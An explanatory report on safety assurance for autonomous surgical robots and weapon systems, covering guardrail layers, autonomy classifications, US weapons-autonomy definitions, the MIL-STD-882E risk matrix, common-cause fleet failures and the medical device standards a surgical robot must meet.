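# Safety assurance for autonomous surgical robots and weapon systems, and why guardrail failure there is treated as especially severe

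## What guardrails are, and how much surgical robots and weapons do on their own

Safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually present the result as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For surgical robots and autonomous weapon systems, much of that argument concerns guardrails, the measures that keep the machine within safe limits. A surgical robot moves instruments inside or against a patient's body, with more or less help from a surgeon. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets with no further human action. Both can kill within seconds of a mistake, and nobody can fully describe in advance the living body or battlefield in which they work.

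### A cutter near an artery, a battery tracking an aircraft

A robot arm can shape the end of a patient's thigh bone to fit an artificial knee. The artery that supplies the lower leg runs just behind the joint, so a running cutter there is a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm. Severity is how bad that harm would be, and engineers judge it separately from how likely the harm is. Cutting the artery can cause the patient to lose the leg or die, so its severity is high even if it happens only once in a hundred thousand operations.

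The arm has several guardrails against this. Its software sets a three-dimensional boundary around the planned cut, and the motors resist when the surgeon pushes the cutter towards the edge. An interlock (a device or check that blocks a dangerous action until specified conditions are met) cuts power to the cutter unless the surgeon's foot is on the pedal and the tracking camera has the markers on the bone in view. If the camera loses the markers, the cutter stops and the arm stays still. This is the robot's safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm. When the robot stops, the patient is still asleep with the bone partly cut, and the surgeon can finish the cut with a hand saw.

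For an air-defence battery whose radar has picked up an aircraft that doesn't answer radio calls, the hazard is an armed launcher pointed at what may be an airliner. An interlock might block the launch until the aircraft has failed to answer an electronic challenge that friendly military aircraft answer automatically and an officer has consented at the console. The closest thing to a safe state is to hold fire and keep tracking the aircraft.

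Holding fire is only the nearest thing a weapon has to a safe state, because the aircraft may be a bomber. Some tasks have no safe state, and in others a machine can lose its safe state within seconds. A surgical robot can hold still without harm while its cutter is in bone, but if the cutter has nicked an artery, the patient bleeds while the robot holds still.

### Four layers

Physical guardrails work without any computation. Examples are a motor too weak to push an instrument through tissue and steel stops that keep a ship's gun from turning towards its own deck. Such guardrails are hard to defeat but crude, since a steel stop limits where the gun can point regardless of whether the target is an airliner or a bomber.

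Software guardrails can be far more discriminating, but they depend on accurate data. They generally take the form of a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each action during operation and can block it or switch to a simpler, trusted controller. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, lists five possible outputs for such a check: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a safe stop, or pass the decision to a human. Its worked example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. The robot covers 0.30 m during the quarter-second delay between sensing and braking, then needs 0.45 m to brake. With an added margin of 0.20 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If an obstruction leaves only 0.80 m that the robot can rely on as clear, the monitor should block the move, however high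 the planning model's confidence. But if the robot's map is out of date and shows an empty aisle, the monitor will allow the move. This is what Or calls a silent failure, because the robot drives on with no system crash or alarm.

A guardrail on a chatbot mostly checks content, such as whether a request is malicious or a reply gives away private data. A guardrail on a machine that moves or fires has to check whether a particular action is safe under current conditions, so it may have to block an innocent instruction because a sensor has drifted.

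The human layer is a person who must approve an action, or who watches and can stop it. People bring knowledge that no sensor supplies. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and an officer with ten seconds to decide can do little to check that output.

Procedural guardrails are rules for how people use a system, such as a training requirement for surgeons, a checklist before the first incision, an air corridor that no battery may fire into, and rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may use force). They are easy to change, but they stop working as soon as someone skips them.

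A system with several guardrails can be less safe than it appears, because one fault can defeat more than one of them. For example, if someone bumps the marker on the patient's bone and it shifts by five millimetres, the software boundary shifts with it. The interlock still registers a marker and leaves the cutter running, and the surgeon's screen shows the cutter safely inside the plan, so all three guardrails have failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The term also covers a software error present in every copy of a system.

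### The scale of surgical autonomy

How much each layer matters depends on how much the machine does by itself. For surgery, the usual measure is the six levels of autonomy that *Medical Robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) proposed.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every motion | da Vinci, a remote-controlled system for keyhole surgery |
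| 1, robot assistance | Guides or resists the surgeon's hand | Keeps continuous control | Mako, an orthopaedic arm that resists at the edge of the planned cut |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task | Starts the task, watches, can stop it | ROBODOC, which mills a cavity in bone for a hip implant |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries one out | Chooses or approves the strategy | STAR, a research robot that has stitched pig intestine |
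| 4, high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation | Supervises | Arguably SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins University prototype that has worked on pig gallbladders outside the body |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

The surgeon's job changes most between levels 1 and 2. Up to level 1, the surgeon controls the instrument continuously, and it stops if the surgeon's hand stops. From level 2, control is discrete, meaning the surgeon starts a task and can then only watch or interrupt it, so the human layer becomes supervision.

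Graders could disagree about some of the levels in the table. da Vinci scales down the surgeon's movements, and Yang and colleagues left such scaling at level 0 because the output is still the motion the surgeon wants. Another grader could call it assistance and assign level 1. A grader who counts ROBODOC's cutting plan as a strategy for the surgeon to approve could move ROBODOC to level 3. The scale also measures who decides, not how dangerous the robot is, and a level 0 robot with a faulty joint can still tear a blood vessel.

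Some surgeons who want much more autonomy do not advocate level 5. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a 2026 news release from the publisher Frontiers, summarises an analysis by Alejandro Granados, Prokar Dasgupta and colleagues at King's College London. They expect the surgeon's role to shift towards supervision and high-level decisions, but want human surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers, which means level 4 at most on the scale.

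### Categories of weapon autonomy

Armed forces have no equivalent scale. Most writers classify weapons by who selects the target, using the categories in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the machine may do nearly everything else, including tracking, timing the shot and steering the missile. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Pentagon's directive treats the supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, since it fires unless someone stops it, though Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions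 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, presents operator supervision as a middle category.

The air-defence battery could operate in all of these modes in one afternoon. If the officer selects a track on the screen and orders a shot at it, the battery is semi-autonomous, with a human "in the loop". If the battery selects the track and fires while the officer watches, ready to abort, it is operator-supervised, with a human "on the loop". If nobody is watching, it is autonomous. Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming weapons do not. The directive does not cover mines.

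### Why the definitions are in dispute

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may already have changed. The wording also matters outside government. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, finds that international forums use no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

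One problem with the usual definition of autonomous weapons is its breadth. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that it includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Anyone who proposes to ban autonomous weapons must therefore either include Harpy or specify which weapons they mean.

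The individual words are also ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford when the Future of Life Institute interviewed her, asked whether "select" in the US definition means anything more than "detect". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 directive referred to a "human operator" and that the 2023 edition dropped "human" but still defines an operator as a person in its glossary. The change therefore probably matters little.

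"Specific target group" is harder to interpret. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general type of target, such as a model of tank. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and therefore whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous.

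How much a weapon does on its own also depends on what its owners let it do. The Altius drones of the US arms maker Anduril can reportedly run an entire mission by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each target. The Turkish drone Kargu-2 may have operated with less human control than its maker, STM, describes. STM says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked convoys and retreating troops without a data link to an operator. STM disputes this. Use also matters under the directive, which counts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The missile's category can therefore depend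 on a procedural guardrail that a commander can change with an order, so it can't be determined from the hardware alone.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover not just the hardware but also the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. Their best point is that the existing test already concerns who selects the target, so a definition limited to the drone misses the software that increasingly does the selecting. They would also include any software agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than "selects and engages without an operator", and it could cover planning tools even when a human approves every output.

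Public sources disagree about whether Russia's V2U drone is fully autonomous. Just Security describes the drone, in use since February 2025, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets with no operator, and cites Ukrainian intelligence for calling it autonomous. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". On this public evidence, the V2U is at best a probable case of full autonomy.

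US practice may be changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

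### Two directions of failure

A guardrail can fail by letting a machine act when it should not, as when a surgical robot's cutter crosses its boundary or an air-defense battery shoots down an airliner. With weapons, this is a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operators did not intend or were not permitted to attack. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

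A guardrail can also fail by stopping a machine that should have acted. Suppose a surgical robot is clamping a bleeding vessel when one joint sensor gives readings that conflict with the others, and the monitor shuts the arm down. If the motors lose power and the jaws relax, the vessel opens. If the motors lock, the clamp holds, but the arm may keep the surgeon from reaching a second bleed. The team would then have to detach the robot and perhaps open the abdomen while the patient loses blood. Regulators can receive adverse event reports about stoppages. These reports record that a device malfunctioned or may have harmed a patient, but they do not establish the cause.

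People can also die when an interceptor fails to launch. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, as the US General Accounting Office (1992) recounted in *Patriot Missile Defense*. A tracking error caused the failure, not a guardrail, but a guardrail that wrongly blocked the launch would have left the barracks just as exposed.

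The Department of Defense allows for this in its definition of failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the definition expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, applied similar reasoning to approvals in a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo did not change the rules on firing.

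With a given set of sensors, a stricter threshold for authorising actions lets fewer unsafe ones through but blocks more safe ones. The cautious monitor that Or describes authorises an action only if it would be safe in every state that the evidence leaves open. When smoke or blood degrades the sensor data, more states stay open, so the monitor lets fewer unsafe actions through but freezes more often, quite possibly when the surgeon or the battery commander most needs the machine to work. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind would do.

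## Why failures in these fields are graded as the most severe

Engineers who set safety thresholds rate severity separately from likelihood because an optimistic guess about likelihood could otherwise hide how bad the outcome would be. The same loose joint could make a surgical robot drop a needle on the floor or drive it into a large vein, but only the second failure can kill the patient.

### The US military's risk matrix

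American weapon programmes grade hazards with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which binds a contractor when the contract calls for it. The standard defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, and has four categories of severity:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
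- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

A single death is enough to put a failure in the top category, Catastrophic. A surgical robot that kills one patient gets the same grade as an air-defense battery that shoots down an airliner with 300 people aboard, or an army truck whose brake failure kills someone. The matrix therefore explains why failures of surgical robots and weapons get the worst grade, but not why anyone should treat them as worse than other fatal accidents.

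Engineers then estimate a probability and read off the level of risk. The figures in the left-hand column are examples from an optional appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
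| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium, however improbable it is, unless it is eliminated. The standard doesn't allow doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment to count as elimination, so a commander can't remove the hazard of an armed launcher from the risk table by ordering the crew to be careful. The ratings for improbable hazards are very coarse, however. An improbable death gets the same Medium rating as an improbable injury that makes someone miss a day's work.

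The numbers are less scientific than they look, because a committee chose them, according to a slide deck from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a US trade body. Other NDIA conference slides (2005) cover the standard's previous edition. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where a probability that low seemed unattainable. The committee had too few levels to make each one ten times less likely than the last, so the Remote level spans a factor of a thousand. A hazard that kills once in 2,000 missions therefore gets the same Serious rating as one that kills once in 900,000.

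Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, an official must accept the remaining risk, and higher risks require more senior officials. Under the previous edition, according to the NDIA slides, the program manager accepted Medium risks, the program executive officer (who oversees several programs) accepted Serious ones, and the armed service's top acquisition official accepted High ones. A 2012 NDIA briefing names the same two officials for Serious and High risks. A representative of the system's users must also formally concur for those two levels, but not for Medium risks. Under this scheme, a program manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, can therefore accept a hazard that is catastrophic but improbable.

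The titles on this ladder are changing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the Pentagon is turning program executive officers into portfolio acquisition executives, who may waive standards unless statute or safety concerns require them. The Air Force made the change on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). How well the safety exception protects MIL-STD-882E from being waived will depend on who decides what counts as a safety concern.

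The labels can change too, because the standard lets organisations tailor the matrix with formal approval. The Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, which sets safety rules for a test centre, relabels the standard's Serious risks as Medium. The commander of a group or division can then approve them without consulting anyone outside the centre, although the same hazards would need more senior approval under the standard's own labels.

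Software is assessed separately from hardware such as valves, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate how often a new program will fail. They decide how closely to examine it based on the severity of the possible outcome and how much control the software has. The most demanding category is autonomous software, which controls dangerous hardware with no opportunity for a planned, safe intervention. If the outcome could be catastrophic, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, they must record the risk as High. The amount of scrutiny an autonomous weapon receives therefore depends largely on severity, and is set before anyone estimates the probability of failure.

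The standard also has optional guidance for grading known software defects. If a defect could contribute to a catastrophe, its grade depends on how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent it: High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. These safeguards have to be independent, unlike the three that a shifted bone marker defeats in the knee operation.

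### Targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as refineries, grades guardrails rather than hazards. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

| SIL | Guardrail needed once a year or less: chance that it fails when needed | Guardrail in frequent or constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
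|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose that once every two years, on any given robot, a surgeon pushes the cutter hard enough to reach the artery if nothing resists. Suppose also that the most anyone will tolerate is one severed artery in 10,000 robot-years. The robot will face 5,000 such pushes in that time, so the software boundary may fail in only one of them, which is SIL 3. If the worst outcome were a bruise, and one bruise in 40 years were tolerable, the boundary could fail once in 20 pushes, which is SIL 1. Severity comes in through the tolerable rate, and people have to choose that rate. (IEC 61508 exempts medical equipment that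 complies with the separate IEC 60601 series, so this only illustrates the method.)

The best-known target is in aviation, where American and European guidance for large airliners limits each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Such a condition would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard. The figure comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided that rate by a hundred. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far more than any test programme could cover. Under the same rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

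### What might set these deaths apart

Because death cannot be undone, it makes sense to have a Catastrophic category, but this is a poor reason to single out surgical robots and weapons, since a fall from a ladder can also kill. Irreversibility does affect when a guardrail has to work. A bank can check some payments after making them because it can reverse a wrong one the next day. Nobody can reverse a severed artery or a missile strike, so surgical robots and weapons need the check before they act.

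There may also be no time to intervene. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) bases his argument on "damage potential", the amount of damage a failing system could do before a person could correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on the type of armament and target, the delay before correction, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the area within reach. Suppose a missile battery mistakes airliners for bombers and launches a missile every five seconds, starting at once. If the officer in charge takes 18 seconds to understand what is happening and abort, the battery will have launched four missiles. If it had needed approval for each shot, the officer could have stopped it after the first. In the worst case, Scharre argues, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of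 ammunition.

Having a human in the loop mainly limits the damage. Scharre doesn't claim it would prevent the first mistake, because the officer may learn that the battery is wrong only when the first missile hits. A human with an abort button doesn't always help either. Scharre compares this to handing someone the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, which he calls an illusion of control if the person isn't paying attention. His argument is based on how such weapons would work, not on incidents with them, but it assumes only that the weapon can attack again faster than a person can react.

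A surgical robot can also cause a first injury too quickly for a surgeon to count on preventing it. A cutter moving at 50 millimetres per second covers the last centimetre to an artery in a fifth of a second. But the surgeon is in the room and may have minutes to clamp the vessel, and the robot can't go on to another patient until someone brings one in. Repeated harm before anyone intervenes is therefore mostly a risk with weapons.

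The lack of a safe state applies less evenly across these systems. A battery under attack and a robot beside a bleeding vessel have no safe state, but a drone sent to look for tanks can often abort its mission and crash in an empty field. Airliners have no safe state in mid-air either, so designers use duplicate systems to keep the aircraft flying after a failure. The lack of a safe state is therefore a reason to build machines that can keep working safely after a failure, because an emergency stop alone isn't enough.

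In both fields, a software defect can be present in every copy of a machine. Scharre points out that if one autonomous weapon has a software flaw, identical weapons probably have it too, so armed forces need to consider the damage they could all do together. He recounts that the computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed how the date line would affect the software, and duplicate computers running the same code would not have helped. Scharre also reports that rigorous testing can, in some cases, reduce errors to 0.1 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a fighter such as the F-35, with more than 20 million lines, would still have about 2,000 errors, though most of them might be harmless.

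Surgical robots share software, as weapons do, but they operate at different times and in different hospitals, so a manufacturer may be able to warn other hospitals after the first few injuries. Armed forces often use many identical weapons together, in the same weather and against the same enemy, so a shared flaw could make many of them fail at once. The enemy may also look for the flaw and trigger it on purpose.

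The reason most particular to weapons is that they are designed to kill. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. Because weapons are supposed to cause harm, the UN disarmament research institute's paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UNIDIR, 2016) defines an accident by intention, as harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. An accident can therefore happen without a malfunction, for example when a warhead works as designed but destroys a bus.

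Safety engineers normally try to remove a hazard first. If they can't, MIL-STD-882E requires them to consider, in order, design changes, protective devices, warnings, and procedures and training. A warhead has to be hazardous to work as a weapon, but design can still reduce the severity of the harm it causes. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm called for safety reviews to consider ways to make a weapon safe, abort it after launch or adjust the size of its blast. An amendment to MIL-STD-882E followed in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as the current version.

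Such features can reduce the number of deaths, but they will rarely move a lethal weapon out of the Catastrophic category. One possible death is enough to keep it there, and an abort works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Surgery has a milder version of this problem. A cutter strong enough to shape bone can also sever an artery, but a robot that only holds a camera can have motors too weak to do much harm.

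Consent separates the two fields more clearly. A surgical patient usually agrees to the operation and expects to benefit from it, while a family driving past an air base hasn't agreed to any risk and may gain nothing from it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a legal test, proposed by the scholar Lior, under which people are liable if they impose a risk out of proportion to any risk the victim creates. Lior's example is a child injured by a security robot in a shopping mall, and the family near the air base has at least as strong a claim. Lack of consent isn't unique to weapons, since pedestrians don't agree to the risk from cars either. A surgical patient's consent also means less if nobody explained how much of the cutting the robot would do by itself.

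Finally, responsibility can be unclear. If a robot makes a bad cut, the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer may each blame another. With weapons, the commander, the operator or the programmer, among others, might be responsible, and a civilian injured abroad may have no court to go to. This is a serious problem in both fields. It doesn't make the injury more severe, but it can make the next accident more likely if nobody is held responsible for the last one. UNIDIR thinks the debate about responsibility misses much of the danger, because making it clear who is to blame does little to prevent a failure that no designer or operator foresaw.

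### Two fleets with the same expected deaths

The effect of copying is easier to see with numbers. Imagine two fleets of 2,000 machines. In fleet A, each machine has its own 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a fault that kills one person. In fleet B, the machines share one defect. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance per year that something triggers it, and then every machine kills one person within the same hour. The expected toll is the same:

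- Fleet A: 2,000 machines × 1/2,000 × 1 death = 1 death a year.
- Fleet B: 1/2,000 × 2,000 deaths = 1 death a year.

But the people running the two fleets would see very different records. Fleet A would have a death in most years, and its chance of going ten years without one is about 1 in 22,000. Fleet B has a 99.5% chance of going ten years without a death. If the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, and the true chance in each case were 1 in 200, Fleet A would have about ten deaths a year and someone would notice quickly. Fleet B would still have a 95% chance of going ten years without a death, so the engineers could learn very little from its good record.

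MIL-STD-882E handles this badly. Counted per machine per year, both hazards have a probability of 1 in 2,000, which makes them Remote and therefore Serious. But the standard also lets a programme count by fleet. Fleet A then has a 63% chance of at least one death in a given year, which is Frequent, so its risk becomes High. Fleet B's disaster still has a chance of 1 in 2,000 and stays Serious. The risk of scattered single deaths would therefore go to a more senior official than the risk of an event that kills 2,000 people in an hour.

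Whether fleet B is worse is debatable. The average person's chance of dying is the same, and a government that spends more to prevent one expected death in fleet B than in fleet A may save fewer lives overall. But 2,000 people injured at once could overwhelm the hospitals that might have saved some of them, and if the machines are weapons, 2,000 wrongful engagements in an hour could start a war. Including those further deaths makes fleet B worse on expected deaths as well.

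For surgical robots, a shared defect can have a lower expected death toll than fleet A's failures. Suppose the same defect causes failures over several weeks, and the manufacturer stops all the robots after 20 deaths. The expected toll falls to 20/2,000, or 0.01 deaths a year, a hundredth of fleet A's. Most of the extra danger of a shared defect comes from how many machines fail before anyone can stop the rest.

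### What a severity ranking can crowd out

Attention and money are limited, so a safety programme that always puts the worst outcome first may neglect smaller harms that happen far more often. Suppose a hospital group performs 100,000 robotic operations a year. One hazard kills a patient once in two million operations, or once every 20 years. Another damages a nerve and permanently weakens a patient's hand once in 500 operations, or 200 times a year. If the group spent its whole safety budget on the fatal hazard because death is worse, it would struggle to justify that decision to the 200 patients injured each year.

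The matrix would not lead to that choice, because it rates the nerve damage (Critical and Occasional) as Serious and the fatal hazard (Catastrophic but Improbable) as only Medium. The objection does apply to the rules for software, which set the amount of analysis regardless of probability. They don't require code analysis for autonomous software that could cause only Marginal injuries, even if such injuries turn out to be common.

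That is a reasonable trade before a machine is in use, because nobody yet has good data on how often its software will fail. Common harms also produce evidence once the machine is in use. Two hundred weak hands a year lead to complaints, reports and perhaps lawsuits, and MIL-STD-882E requires officials to accept a revised risk when new data show that a hazard is worse than they thought. Fleet B's defect may leave no such evidence until the day it kills 2,000 people, so it has to be found beforehand. Giving rare catastrophes the most scrutiny at the design stage makes sense, as long as someone later collects reports of the smaller injuries and has the money to act on them.

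## What must be shown before a medical robot may treat patients

The maker of a surgical robot does most of the work of showing that it is safe. A regulator reviews the maker's records and can ask for more, but it rarely repeats the tests.

Suppose a company has built a robotic arm that sews two ends of bowel together after a surgeon has cut out a tumour. The surgeon marks where to join them and approves a plan of stitches. A camera and a learned model (software trained on example images) then find the edges of the tissue, and the arm places stitches three millimetres apart while the surgeon watches with a foot on a stop pedal. The robot is at level 2 or 3 on the scale of surgical autonomy. If it leaves too wide a gap between stitches, the bowel can leak days later and cause a fatal infection.

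### Hazards: ISO 14971

The manufacturer starts with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer must first write down how much risk it will accept, then list the hazards, estimate each risk, reduce it and judge the remaining risk. The records form a risk management file.

Risk combines severity and probability, as in the US military's matrix, but engineers often split the probability into the chance of an error and the chance that the error causes harm. If the learned model misjudges the tissue edge and leaves a wide gap in 1 operation in 500, and 1 in 10 of those gaps leaks, the chance of a leak from this cause is 1/500 × 1/10, or 1 in 5,000 operations.

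The company must try design changes and protective measures before warnings and training, as US weapon programmes must. It might add a monitor that measures each gap and stops the arm if one is too wide. If the monitor catches nine in ten of the wide gaps, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the model, blood on the lens can cause errors in both. If the monitor then catches only half of the wide gaps, the true risk is 1 in 10,000, five times the figure in the file. The standard also requires the company to look for risks that its safeguards create. The monitor could stop the arm with the bowel half closed, so the company has to show that the surgeon can finish by hand.

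ISO 14971 lets the company set its own limit on acceptable risk. If the company can't practicably get below that limit, it may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. This makes sense for a robot whose joins leak less often than a surgeon's, provided the company has a fair estimate of how often a surgeon's joins leak. The mistake most likely to go unnoticed at this stage is leaving out a hazard. For example, if nobody lists slack thread as a hazard, nobody will test for it later.

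### Code: IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, class B software could contribute to a lesser injury, and class A software can't create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer may count safeguards outside the software but must assume that the software itself will fail, so it can't justify a lower class by arguing that a bug is unlikely. A mechanical clutch that limits how hard the arm can pull might lower the class of the program that sets thread tension. No such device prevents wide gaps between stitches, so the program that places the stitches is class C.

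For class C, the company must produce written requirements, an architecture, a detailed design for each unit of code, test results, and a list of the outside software it uses. It must also trace each software-related hazard to the measure that controls it. The program that stores videos of operations can be in a lower class if the company shows that the program can't interfere with the stitching. A failure might begin when an engineer updates an outside image library and the new version swaps the red and blue channels. Nobody reruns the tests on bloody tissue, and the robot starts to misjudge edges.

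These requirements don't work well for a learned model. The code that runs a neural network can be short and fully documented, but the robot's ability to find a tissue edge depends on perhaps millions of numbers set during training. No engineer chose those numbers to meet a requirement, so tracing the requirement to code reveals little. The company needs other evidence, above all the model's results on patients whose images were not in its training data.

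### The arm: IEC 80601-2-77

The IEC 60601 series covers the safety of electrical medical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. Under these standards, the company must identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk, and set limits for those functions. For the suturing robot, the company might specify that the needle stays within 1 mm of the planned path and stops within a tenth of a second of the surgeon pressing the pedal. At 20 mm per second, the needle would travel up to 2 mm before stopping.

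The equipment must also remain safe when any single safeguard fails or any single abnormal condition occurs. Test engineers might disconnect a joint sensor while the needle is halfway through a piece of pig bowel. To pass, the arm must hold still so that it doesn't tear the tissue, and release the needle on command so that the surgeon can free it. Blood on the lens is a single abnormal condition that defeats both the model and the monitor, but the engineers will test for it only if they have noticed that the two share a camera.

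### The people: usability testing

The company then has to show that surgeons and nurses can use the robot safely. Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, the company watches people use the robot in simulated operations, fixes what confuses them, and runs a final test on the finished design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that this final test include at least 15 people from each group of users.

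The surgeon's most important task is to notice a bad stitch and press stop. If four of 15 surgeons fail to stop the robot when it sews through the wrong layer of tissue, the company has to change the design, for example by making the robot pause after each stitch. Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. A mistake that 10% of surgeons would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but a mistake that 2% would make has only a 26% chance.

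In the slide presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns of automation bias and of errors that a machine carries out before anyone can interrupt it. Agler adds that people who handle a device less may lose track of the patient's condition. They may also distrust the machine and reject correct actions, which would deprive patients of the benefit. The company should therefore also test whether surgeons stop the suturing robot when it is stitching correctly.

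### Evidence from patients

Testing usually moves from the bench to animals and then to patients. In the United States, a trial of a device that poses a serious risk needs the FDA's permission and an ethics board's approval. The company must state in advance what it will measure, such as leaks within 30 days, and should count every operation in which the surgeon took over. Suppose 3% of the robot's joins leaked, compared with 5% of those sewn by hand, but surgeons took over in 30 of 100 robotic operations, probably the hard ones. The trial would then be good evidence for using the robot with a skilled surgeon ready to take over, but weak evidence for the robot's own stitching.

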